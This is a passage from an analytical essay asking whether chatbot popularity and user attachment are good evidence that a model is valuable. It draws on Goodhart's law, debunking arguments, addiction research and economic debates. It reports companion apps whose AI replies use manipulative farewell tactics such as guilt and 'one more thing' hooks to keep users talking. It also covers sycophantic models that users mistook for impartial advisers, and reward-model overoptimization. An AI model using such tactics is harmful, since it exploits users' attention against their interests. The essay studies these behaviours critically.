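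3. Putting the winning score into the second step gives an expected value of 2.51 / √(1 + σ²).

| Variance of appeal | Expected winning score | Expected value of the winner | Share of the score that is value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 20% |

From the top row to the bottom row, appeal varies more, the winning score doubles, and the winner's lead over the average in value halves. A company in the bottom row would see the most popular candidate by far and have good statistical grounds for saying that users preferred it, but it could have had a more valuable model if appeal had varied less.

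Appeal does this damage only when it varies between candidates. If the company made every candidate exactly three points more charming, all the scores would rise by three and the same candidate would win. Approval training can therefore make a model's total popularity unreliable as evidence while leaving comparisons between models fairly informative, as long as their developers have all trained equally hard for charm.

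In this example, selecting for popularity always selects for value to some extent. Even in the bottom row, the most popular of the 100 candidates has an expected value of 1.1, compared with zero for one picked at random, and it is better than the average candidate about 89% of the time. With 10,000 candidates, the winner's expected value would rise to 1.7.

### Goodhart's law

The example is a simple case of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Popularity may track value well among models that nobody has built to be popular, but the connection weakens once companies select for popularity.

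Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The hundred candidates are an example of the kind they call regressional, in which the measure differs from the goal by some error, so choosing the highest measure partly selects for error. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It describes this kind as the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' theorem shows how much to correct for the error.

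The simplest form of discounting for the hundred candidates is to multiply each score by 1 / (1 + σ²), where σ² is the variance of appeal. A company that knew this variance to be 4 would read a score of 5.6 as a value of about 1.1, and would not be disappointed by the model's later performance. But the correction shrinks every score by the same factor, so the company still picks the same winner. It has a more realistic estimate of that model's value, but to choose a better model it would need a measure that depends less on appeal.

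The example of the hundred candidates also rests on assumptions that may be too optimistic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) analyses the same set-up, in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the noise is normally distributed and nothing else goes wrong, the true reward always rises with the proxy. In the paper's experiments it did not always rise, so either the noise was not normally distributed or another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

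The distribution of the error matters because selection keeps only the extremes. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the law is very weak when the error is normally distributed, because the correlation between measure and goal fades slowly as selection gets stricter. If the error follows a power law, in which enormous values are rare but not negligible, the correlation can turn negative. In that case, the paper suggests, keeping less than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive even when measure and goal have a correlation of 0.99. Picking one in a hundred is far stricter than that. Nobody knows which distribution the appeal of chatbots follows. Under a power law, an occasional version would have an extraordinary hold on people, unrelated to its value, and a company picking the top scorer would be likely to pick that version.

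The other assumption is that value and appeal are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and classifies outcomes by what happens to the goal as selection on the measure gets stricter. The outcomes range from no Goodhart effect, where the measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum, to the strong form, where the goal falls to its minimum.

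It is easy to see how much this matters by letting value and appeal move together among the hundred candidates. Write c for their covariance, which is positive if the more valuable candidates also tend to be more appealing. The expected value of a candidate with score s becomes

s × (1 + c) / (1 + σ² + 2c).

If the variance of appeal stays at 4 and value and appeal have a correlation of +0.5, then c = 1, and the winner's expected value is about 1.9 instead of 1.1. If the correlation is −0.6, then c = −1.2. The winner still has a high score, about 4.0, but its expected value is −0.3, so the company would have done better to pick a candidate at random. This is true whenever the correlation is below −0.5.

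Whether the correlation is positive or negative probably depends on the trait. Clear explanations raise it, while omissions that users welcome, such as the missing rent, lower it. The sceptic's case is therefore strongest where users most often need to hear things they would rather not hear.

The remaining three kinds on Manheim and Garrabrant's list are easy to recognise in chatbots:

- Extremal: the link between measure and goal holds over the usual range and fails outside it. Some encouragement helps most people finish what they are doing, and an unbroken stream of it helps nobody judge a budget. *Embedded Agency* warns that this kind is harder to anticipate, because the change can be abrupt.
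- Causal: the measure goes with the goal but doesn't produce it. People return to a chatbot that has helped them. If the company sends them reminders, they may return more often, and they are no better helped.
- Adversarial: somebody games the measure. A developer might tune a model to win votes on a public leaderboard, knowing that customers take the ranking for a sign of quality.

All four assume users don't change. *On Goodhart's law* singles out systems that can alter their own surroundings, such as recommendation algorithms that may foster addictive behaviour in very large numbers of people. A chatbot that changes its users' tastes is one of these systems, so the variance of appeal measured before people used it will not give the right discount afterwards.

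### Debunking arguments

The sceptic's reasoning closely resembles a kind of argument that Roger White examines in *You just believe that because* (2010), named after a phrase people use to belittle each other's convictions. White starts with an innocent case. He believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory is a cause of his belief, but it is also his ground for it, a reason that might justify it. People use the phrase to belittle a belief when they offer a cause that isn't a ground. For example, "You like this model because it found the mistake in your budget" gives a ground for liking the model, while "You like it because a company trained it until people liked it" gives only a cause.

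A debunking argument tries to use the cause of a belief as a reason to give it up. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* gives the usual form, following the philosopher Guy Kahane. Some process explains why we believe X, and the process would have led us to believe X whether or not X was true. If we learn this, we should abandon the belief. In the paper's example, a person believes sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learns they have caught a virus that makes its hosts believe this.

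The natural reply is that a belief's cause counts against it only if that cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Most people believe that seven eights are fifty-six because a teacher drilled it into them, but this doesn't undermine the belief, because the teacher would not have drilled them in a false answer. Approval training is only sometimes reliable in this way. It tends to produce demand for models with good results when users can check those results, but it may produce demand for whatever pleases users when they can't.

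The likelihood ratio makes this a matter of degree. A process that is insensitive to the truth has a ratio of 1, and the form that Kahane set out covers only that case. The trained model in the example has a ratio of 1.25, so it is nearly insensitive. A ratio of exactly 1 would return us to the probability we started from, so someone whose only reason for believing in a model was its popularity should stop believing in it, but should not conclude that it is worthless.

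In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) examines when a belief's origin should worry us. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. The fact that he had studied at Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound. Vavova calls a factor like this an irrelevant influence, meaning that it has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. She treats whether the influence is a problem as a separate question, because every belief has some irrelevant influence behind it, and if all of them were damaging we could believe nothing.

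Vavova argues that an irrelevant influence matters when learning of it gives us evidence that we have made a mistake. It is not enough that we would have believed something else without the influence. Sometimes we can't even make that comparison. Evolution, for example, has influenced our beliefs (Vavova cites Sharon Street's 2006 work on this), but without it we would not exist to believe anything.

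Users would not want ChatGPT if OpenAI had not trained it, but this common reason for dismissing demand has the same problem. Without training there would be no ChatGPT, only a base model that doesn't reliably answer questions. It is more useful to ask whether users would have wanted the model just as much if OpenAI had trained it the same way but it had done them no good.

Ronald Dworkin argued that someone with good reasons for a belief can treat it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. A loyal user could likewise answer that the model helps, and that the training which made it likeable was a happy accident. Vavova objects that this reasoning would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of error. A person who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt the belief, however sure they feel. Dworkin's reply works for a user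 who can point to results outside the conversation, such as code that runs or a debt now paid off. It is much weaker if the user's only reason is that the model seems wise and fair, because a flattering model would seem so too.

According to Vavova, White thinks that irrelevant influences on a belief don't by themselves give us reason to doubt it. The reason comes from something else, such as the discovery that equally intelligent people disagree. Applied to chatbots, this would mean that critics should stop talking about training and point to direct evidence that users are mistaken. Direct evidence is better, but knowing about the training is enough to raise our estimate of q, the chance that a worthless model would be popular, even if every user agreed.

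Another defence is that tastes differ. Two sensible people may weigh warmth against accuracy differently, and the fact that a different history would have given each the other's preference doesn't discredit either preference. Vavova considers the parallel defence for beliefs, that the same evidence can support more than one rational conclusion, and replies that people can still fall short of their own standards. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who mistook a sycophantic AI for an impartial adviser may be an example, since they misjudged it by their own standard.

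Many real cases won't have a clear verdict. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up. He argues that a person in such a case has a reason to look into the matter further. That seems the right response for most chatbot users, and for the company too, since q is unknown and neither can say how large the discount should be. Whether an attachment's origin also makes it worth less, and not just weaker evidence, is a separate question.

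### When a company asks its own model for approval

AI developers face the same problem when they ask a model what it thinks of its training, since that training may have shaped the answer. One example is *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic describes the character and values it intends for Claude. Askell and Carlsmith write there that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. They also hope Claude will come to endorse the document's values after careful reflection, and Anthropic collects comments on the text from current Claude models.

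Training a model on the document should, if it works at all, incline the model to approve of it, and would probably do so even if the document were moderately bad. By the sceptic's argument, Claude's approval is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic chose the right values. Asking many copies of the model would hardly help, for the same reason that a million users of one chatbot don't supply a million independent opinions. An objection would be more informative, because the training makes objections less likely. Askell and Carlsmith explicitly ask for them, writing that if Claude disagrees with something after genuine reflection, "we want to know about it".

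They also value endorsement for a reason that doesn't depend on its being evidence. They argue that values merely imposed on a model are likely to give way under pressure, while values it has examined and accepted should hold up better. A company could want its model to endorse the document for that reason without treating the endorsement as proof that the document is right.

Their standard for trust in AI is close to the debunkers' test. They write that relying on a source one can't check is healthy if the source is reliable and the trust is "suitably sensitive" to that reliability, as with a good encyclopedia. People's trust in a chatbot should therefore fall if its answers get worse. A/B tests that reward a version for keeping its users can't establish whether it would, because they measure how much people rely on the model, not whether they would stop if it became unreliable.

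## Wanting, liking and benefiting: what research on addictive products adds

Someone can go back to a chatbot every evening without enjoying it much, or enjoy it without being better off. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure of having it. Benefiting means gaining value, whether as help with a task, better wellbeing, or a result the person would endorse on informed reflection. The three usually go together, as when a hungry person eats a good meal.

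A thumbs-up mostly records liking, while a return visit or a protest against a model's retirement mostly records wanting. None of the usual demand signals records benefit directly. If wanting can grow while liking and benefit stay the same, a company's retention could rise without the company having improved anything for the people who return.

### How wanting can grow on its own

Much of the evidence that wanting and liking are separate comes from rats. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that in the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do, so experimenters can see whether they like something. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain regions never ate, drank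 or pursued any other reward on their own, but they still licked their lips when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food harder but showed no more signs of pleasure in it than before.

In 1993 Robinson and Berridge combined this result with two others to form the incentive-sensitization theory:

1. In vulnerable people, repeated but intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system respond more strongly to the drug and to cues associated with it. This change is sensitization.
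2. Sensitization lasts for months or years, even if the person stops taking the drug.
3. Dopamine produces wanting and doesn't produce liking.

A cue, such as the sight of a syringe, can therefore trigger an increasingly strong urge while the drug gives no more pleasure than before. The theory also explains why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, which is hard to explain if they take drugs mainly to avoid feeling ill.

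Critics have often assumed that the theory requires pleasure to fall. Robinson and Berridge say it doesn't, though they accept some of the blame for the confusion because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. A chatbot company therefore can't rule out a problem by showing that its regular users still enjoy the product.

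Asking people what they want isn't always enough either. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine and another for saline. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Most people who take an addictive drug don't become addicted to it. Among those who try heroin, 25–40% do, and under 4% of patients who receive opioids for pain develop problematic use. Average outcomes across all users can therefore look harmless even if a minority is seriously harmed.

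The theory was originally about drugs, and how far it applies to products is less certain. Brain imaging has found that gambling cues provoke unusually strong responses in compulsive gamblers, and Robinson and Berridge now believe that some vulnerable people become sensitized through the activity alone. They also point to Parkinson's patients on medicines that directly stimulate dopamine receptors. Up to 45% of these patients may experience strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. But these patients are taking a drug, so their cases support the proposed mechanism without showing that a product alone can trigger it.

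Uncertain rewards may make people want a product more. Rats find a cue more attractive if food follows it half the time than if food follows it every time. Slot machines have always depended on uncertain rewards, and their designers have had decades to learn what else keeps people playing.

### How designers tuned slot machines to time

For *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll did research in Las Vegas between 1992 and 2007, interviewing gamblers and the people who built and marketed gambling machines. One gambler, Mollie, had cashed in her life insurance to play video poker. She told Schüll that she wasn't playing to win, and that she put her winnings back into the machine. She played to stay in "the machine zone", a trance in which nothing outside the game matters, and when she asked herself whether it was about enjoyment, she answered no.

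No single invention produced this state. Designers arrived at it through a series of changes, which Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* sets out in order:

1. They replaced levers with buttons and mechanical reels with video screens, which made games three to four times faster. One manufacturer aimed for 3.5 seconds a game.
2. They replaced coins with cards. Players no longer had to stop to feed the machine, and the money felt less real.
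3. They enlarged the window so that players could see the symbols above and below the winning line. Players then saw more near misses, in which a jackpot seems to have been one row away. Software later let designers produce near misses more often than chance would.
4. They let players bet on dozens of lines at once. Someone who bets 50 cents and gets 20 back has lost 30 cents, but the machine celebrates with lights and music.

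The gambling industry learned from video poker how valuable playing time was. According to Schüll, $100 lasted about an hour on an ordinary slot machine and about two hours on video poker. Video poker therefore took in half as much per hour, but it earned twice as much overall because gamblers played it four times as long. It kept them playing by paying out small amounts often. Players came to expect frequent small wins, so designers made the next machines pay out even more often. Training could change chatbots in a similar way if users' tastes adjusted to each new version.

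The industry called what it sold "time-on-device", and its representatives said gamblers desired it. They had good evidence, since players like Mollie did want more time. But designers tended to explain this wanting as enjoyment. One designer, Gardner Grout, began his interview with Schüll by saying that people want entertainment. By the end he had said that the best customers aren't interested in entertainment and "want to be totally absorbed".

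Designers can make a product addictive without intending harm. The director of responsible gambling at IGT, a large manufacturer of gambling machines, defended its designers by saying that they "don't even think about addiction" because they are busy trying to beat their competitors. A company could likewise A/B test an AI model for retention only to beat its competitors.

Revenue was a poor guide to how the typical gambler was doing. About 1–2% of the population meet the criteria for pathological gambling at any time, and another 3–4% have a milder problem. But the studies that Schüll cites attribute between 30% and 60% of gambling revenue to problem gamblers. Any total of money or hours gives most weight to the heaviest users, who may also be the worst off. Day-30 retention is less skewed by heavy users because it counts each user once, however long they use the product.

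Schüll met most of her gamblers through Gamblers Anonymous and a clinic, so their accounts can't show how common Mollie's experience is. The American Gaming Association argued in 2010 that the problem lies "within the individuals" and not in the machines. But one study found that regular players of video gambling machines became addicted after about one year, even if they had previously gambled in other ways without trouble. Other gamblers took three and a half years. Since people choose what to play, the difference may partly reflect who is drawn to machines. A federal commission in Australia concluded that gamblers' problems came as much from the technology and the venues as from the gamblers' own traits.

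### Four weeks with a friendly AI

Chatbots allow a cleaner test, because researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of the same model. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used this method to examine whether wanting and liking separate when people talk regularly to an AI that behaves like a friend.

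The researchers used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers as it processes text. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, that changes the model's manner when added to the numbers at one layer. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotions, claim to have had experiences and take a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged. Steering gave them finer control than written instructions, and users could not override the assigned manner through conversation.

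The trial involved 3,534 UK adults in two studies. In the main study, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version, a subject (personal matters or UK policy) and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In the second study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

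The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (+0.5 and +1) with the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1) in the main study. The scales run from 0 to 100 except where the table gives standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people typically differ.

| What it bears on | Measure | Seeking versions compared with avoiding versions |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | How engaging, first session | +11 points |
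| Liking | How engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Wanting | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Wanting | Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Benefiting | How helpful, by users' own ratings | +0.2 points, no detectable difference |
| Benefiting | Emotional health | 0.00 SD, no detectable difference |
| Benefiting | Social health | +0.04 SD, no detectable difference |

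Over time, people found the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging, so the gap between them narrowed. Companies usually collect preferences after a single interaction, when the friendly versions had their largest advantage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overestimate how much people will approve of a friendly manner in the long run.

Sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew in every group, and slightly faster with the friendly versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Participants also felt less understood as the month went on, particularly with the friendly versions, though these still scored ten points higher on average. In the single-session study, the friendly versions had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later, which suggests that repetition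 matters.

The study found no detectable health benefit from a friendlier manner, and its estimates are fairly precise. The 95% confidence intervals run from −0.05 to +0.05 SD for emotional health and from −0.02 to +0.10 SD for social health, so an average gain of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely. People did feel a little better immediately after talking to a friendly version, by 2.5 points, but this boost shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD. These results don't rule out a benefit from talking to an AI, because both the friendlier and the less friendly groups talked to one.

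Kirk and colleagues cite other studies reporting that AI companions improve mood, reduce loneliness and, for some users, relieve suicidal thoughts. These results are compatible with their own. A lonely person may be better off with a chatbot than with nobody, but no better off with a warm chatbot than with a plain one. If so, the company can fairly claim some of the value of companionship, but extra demand for the warmer version would be a contaminated signal of benefit to users.

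### How many people wanted it more and liked it less

Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each participant's liking and wanting changed over the month:

- 45% rose in both
- 18% fell in both
- 14% liked the AI more while wanting it less
- 23% wanted it more while liking it less.

They interpret the last pattern as a sign that dependency may be forming. The 23% figure calls for caution because it includes people who talked to the cold versions and counts any rise or fall, however small. The friendly versions produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them. Together with the reported odds ratio, that implies a rate of about 25% with the friendly versions and 21% with the cold ones. The difference was larger for people who discussed personal matters with a friendly version, with one additional case for every 11 people compared with those who discussed policy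 with a cold version. Even in that group, most of the people who showed the pattern would probably have shown it anyway.

The trial's measure of wanting also differs from what Robinson and Berridge mean by the word. Sadness at the end of a week's conversations resembles withdrawal distress, which they regard as a shorter-lived part of addiction than sensitized wanting. The question about future companionship is closer, but it records a deliberate intention, whereas sensitized wanting can be an urge that a person doesn't notice or endorse. Because sensitization doesn't require liking to fall, some of the 45% whose wanting and liking both rose could still have come to want the AI out of proportion to their enjoyment of it. The trial is stronger evidence that attachment and enjoyment can change independently than that anyone was becoming addicted.

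The studies included one test of behavior. At the end of each study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI or leave at once, for the same pay. In the month-long study, 44% chose to say goodbye. On average, the friendly versions had no detectable effect on this choice, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. The strongest evidence of attachment therefore comes from self-reports.

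The steering vector also changed how sycophantic the model was, as well as how friendly it was. The model's sycophancy score on standard tests rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than participants experienced. Some of the effects may therefore come from the model agreeing with participants, which Cheng and colleagues found could win approval without warmth. Llama 3.1 was far smaller than the leading models of its time, and participants had short conversations that researchers assigned and paid for. People who seek out a companion when they are lonely might gain more than these participants did, or become more attached.

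### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Some products go beyond general friendliness and use more specific tactics to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, which signals that the user is about to leave. In one of the datasets the researchers checked, 23% of conversations included a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

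The researchers tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell, and two of them judged each of the 200 replies per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the AI would suffer. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies, so a companion app can work without these tactics.

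The source of the replies is unclear. Training may have favoured them, a developer may have asked for them in written instructions, or they may have come from the characters, many of which users write themselves on some of these apps. In 2023, Chai Research had trained on users' behaviour to raise retention, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five, which is one reason to be cautious about blaming approval training for the tactic.

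To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each person said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. After a plain goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages. They sent more after all five manipulative replies, and the most effective, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", led to an average of 3.60. The paper's abstract gives the largest increase in engagement as 14 times. The message averages imply nearly 16 times, while time spent rose about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. These ratios are large because the baseline was small, and the absolute gains were about 3.4 messages and 82 seconds.

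Enjoyment did not explain the increase. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the "one more thing" reply expected no more enjoyment from continuing than those who received a plain goodbye, but they were much more curious about what the AI would say. With the more forceful tactics, anger helped explain the extra messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the user repeated that they were leaving. Some users were polite, while one asked, "Are you threatening me?" Meta measured engagement by whether the user sent another message within ten minutes, so it would have counted that question in favor of the previous reply.

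This is wanting without extra liking, but it probably isn't sensitization, because the reply worked on people who had never used the AI before, and worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The simplest explanation is that it exploited an ordinary dislike of not knowing what someone was about to say. The experiments didn't follow people to the next day, so we can't tell from them whether the tactic raises retention or drives users away.

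In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 people one of the replies and asked how they would respond to an app that sent it. Replies that pleaded with the user or pretended to restrain them made people more inclined to stop using the app and warn others. The "one more thing" reply had neither effect, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. This suggests that a company that watched for complaints and cancellations would have little reason to remove the reply that kept users longest.

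### Where the comparison with addiction fails

The theory of sensitization was developed to explain the effects of drugs, and chatbots contain no drug. People can become addicted to gambling, which doesn't involve a drug either, but not every strong attachment is an addiction. Robinson and Berridge use the theory to explain intense urges that persist despite serious harm and often despite a sincere wish to stop. Many people who protest when a company retires a model don't want to stop using it, and some can say how it helped them. People also commonly miss things they found useful, as a programmer may miss an editor that hasn't excited them for years.

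A larger dose of an addictive substance or activity typically makes dependence worse, but in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, both appeal and attachment peaked at a strength of about +0.5. Both were lower at +1, where the AI's displays of emotion seem to have put people off. This gives companies a reason to avoid the most effusive models, but it offers less protection against attachment, because a company that trained on approval would tend to move towards the peak of appeal, where attachment was also strongest. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at about +0.28, with the trend rising.

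Most importantly, people use chatbots for things other than the experience of using them. A slot machine offers Mollie nothing after she stops playing, while someone who asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet leaves with a working spreadsheet. Time spent with a chatbot can therefore reflect benefit or harm, whereas more time at a slot machine almost always means more money lost. The business incentives can differ too. A casino earns money from every spin, but when a chatbot subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, longer chats cost the company more. A chatbot funded by advertising has incentives closer to the casino's.

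The comparison is more useful for particular features than for chatbots as a whole. KQED's *What Slot Machines and Apps Have in Common* lists four features that, according to Schüll and the psychiatrist Jonathan Morrow, make apps hard to put down: people use them alone, they never run out, they respond fast, and they keep offering something close to what the user wants. Chatbots clearly share the first two, and usually the third. The fourth describes the "one more thing" reply, which holds something back, much better than it describes a good chatbot's direct answer to an ordinary question. Someone deciding how far to discount a chatbot's retention could start by checking whether it holds things back like this and how many of its users come for company.

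### Courts and regulators

Regulators of gambling machines can help players control themselves, or they can change the machines. The first approach includes spending limits that players set themselves, which a game designer quoted by Astral Codex Ten called "seatbelts that you can refuse to wear". The second includes slower reels, compulsory breaks, an on-screen clock, and the removal of near misses and disguised losses, all of which Schüll discusses. Design changes don't always work as intended, since slower reels may lead people to play longer.

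KQED reports that verdicts in two American cases in 2026 found social media companies liable for endangering and harming children. In the California trial, according to Michigan Public (2026), the lawyer who argued the case against Meta and Google said that the companies had built their apps to work like "digital casinos". On that argument, the hours that children spend on an app are evidence against the company, which would normally present them as proof that people value its product. Meta and Google are appealing and dispute that their products are addictive. Both cases concerned children and social media, so they leave open how a court would treat an adult's attachment to a chatbot, especially one that the adult also uses for work.

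## Does the origin of an attachment discredit it?

A woman agrees to look after a friend's dog for a month. The friend then moves abroad, and a year later the woman can't imagine giving the dog up. Her attachment is poor evidence that she needed a dog, because she would probably have grown fond of it whether she needed one or not. But she enjoys its company now, and it would be cruel to take it away. The same may be true of someone attached to a chatbot. Training can make the attachment weak evidence that the model was good for its users to begin with, but the model may still be valuable to this person today.

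How valuable it is depends on the comparison. The table gives invented wellbeing scores, out of 100, for three users.

| User | Before the chatbot | Attached, with the chatbot | Just after losing it | Loss from withdrawal | Gain from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| Ben | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Carla | 50 | 44 | 38 | 6 | −6 |

All three would be worse off tomorrow if the company withdrew the chatbot, and all three could honestly say so. Only Ana is better off than she was before she started using it. Ben's likely distress gives the company a reason to be careful about withdrawing the chatbot, but it isn't a benefit the company has provided. Carla might eventually gain from a withdrawal if she recovered to 50 after a few bad months.

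### Wants that a product creates

Ben has gained a want and the means to satisfy it, and he is no better off. In *The Dependence Effect*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that much of the growth of rich economies may be like this. Economists justified producing more goods by pointing to how much people wanted them. Galbraith replied that production creates many of those wants, passively when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively through advertising. In that case the wants can't show that anyone needed the extra production, which "only fills a void that it has itself created".

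He imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. Finding him the goods would be sensible. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he should get rid of some demons instead of buying more goods.

Galbraith also compares economists who ignore the problem to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking people over with his car to fill them. The injured pedestrians need beds as much as any other patient, but the full beds don't show that the doctor is good for the town. Likewise, a user who grieves for a chatbot may need real support, but the company can't use that grief to justify having trained a model that people would grieve for.

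Galbraith goes further and claims that if advertising can create a want, the want is "not very urgent", since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. This doesn't follow, because a need can be urgent no matter who caused it, as his own example of the doctor shows.

The philosopher Christoph Fehige holds the more general view that we do no good by creating a desire and then satisfying it, because all that matters is that desires aren't frustrated. On this view, a chatbot that makes someone want its company does no good by satisfying that desire, and it does harm if the developer later withdraws the chatbot. But the same would be true of teaching a child to love music, unless the music also served some desire the child already had, and most people would call the music a gain in its own right.

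### What Hayek's reply refutes

Friedrich Hayek's *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) makes a similar objection to Galbraith. Hayek accepted that production creates most wants. He wrote that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else by living among others who enjoy it. But he argued that this doesn't make the learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted literature before somebody produced it, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope was not "original with himself", as Galbraith thought an urgent want must be. Schools employ writers to instil a taste for literature in the young, and few people think this makes the taste worthless.

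The reply refutes any argument that something isn't worth much to you simply because somebody caused you to want it. People felt no need for novels, for example, until writers supplied them. The reply therefore also answers the common complaint that nobody felt the need to confide in a computer program until companies supplied chatbots.

Hayek acknowledged, though, that his reply doesn't cover every way of creating a want. He distinguished between producers who jointly shape the culture in which people form their tastes and a particular producer who deliberately determines what particular consumers want. He conceded that if a producer could do the latter, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". He thought no producer could, because rivals are always making competing offers and other people's example influences consumers far more than any one seller does.

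Approval training doesn't determine what people want either. Users can ignore a chatbot, and most do not fall in love with one. According to OpenAI figures reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o daily shortly before the company retired it in February 2026. But influence comes in degrees, and if Galbraith would be right about a producer who fully determined a want, he is partly right about one who makes it somewhat stronger. A chatbot developer also has much finer control than a publisher had in 1961. Trollope's publisher could advertise a novel, but he couldn't test several versions of each page on randomly chosen readers and print the one that brought the most readers back.

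Hayek's two safeguards may also be weaker here. Rival producers offset each other's influence if they push tastes in different directions, but developers who all train on approval are likely to converge on whatever manner people approve of. The rising trend in relationship-seeking that Kirk and colleagues found across 100 models would fit that explanation. The second safeguard, the example of other people, helps readers of novels, who discuss them with one another and learn what their friends found shallow or false. A conversation with a chatbot is usually private, so the user rarely hears a second opinion about it.

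Hayek doesn't discuss one further difference. A good literature teacher gives pupils the means to criticise the books, including the teacher's favourites. A reader who has learned from *Emma* what a novel can do can more easily tell when the next one is dull. People who use a flattering chatbot don't seem to get better at spotting flattery in the same way, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often mistook it for fairness.

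### The fox and the grapes

Conversely, people can stop wanting something because they can't have it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who sees some grapes, can't reach them and decides that they are sour. Elster called this adaptive preference formation, which Colburn defines in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) as the unconscious altering of our preferences in light of our options. Anyone who measures welfare by satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. Elster objected that we can hardly justify depriving the fox by citing a preference he has only because he expected to be deprived.

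The fox shrinks his wants to fit what he has, so his contentment hides a loss. A product trained on approval can enlarge its users' wants, so that their demand overstates what they have gained. Somebody could test whether the fox really dislikes grapes by lowering the vine and seeing whether he eats. But to find out whether a chatbot has enlarged a want without making the person better off, we need to know how they were doing before they started using it, or how they are doing some months after stopping.

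One person can undergo both changes. A lonely man who has given up on making friends may tell himself that he never wanted any and then come to rely on a chatbot every evening, while the company's data shows only that he is a satisfied customer.

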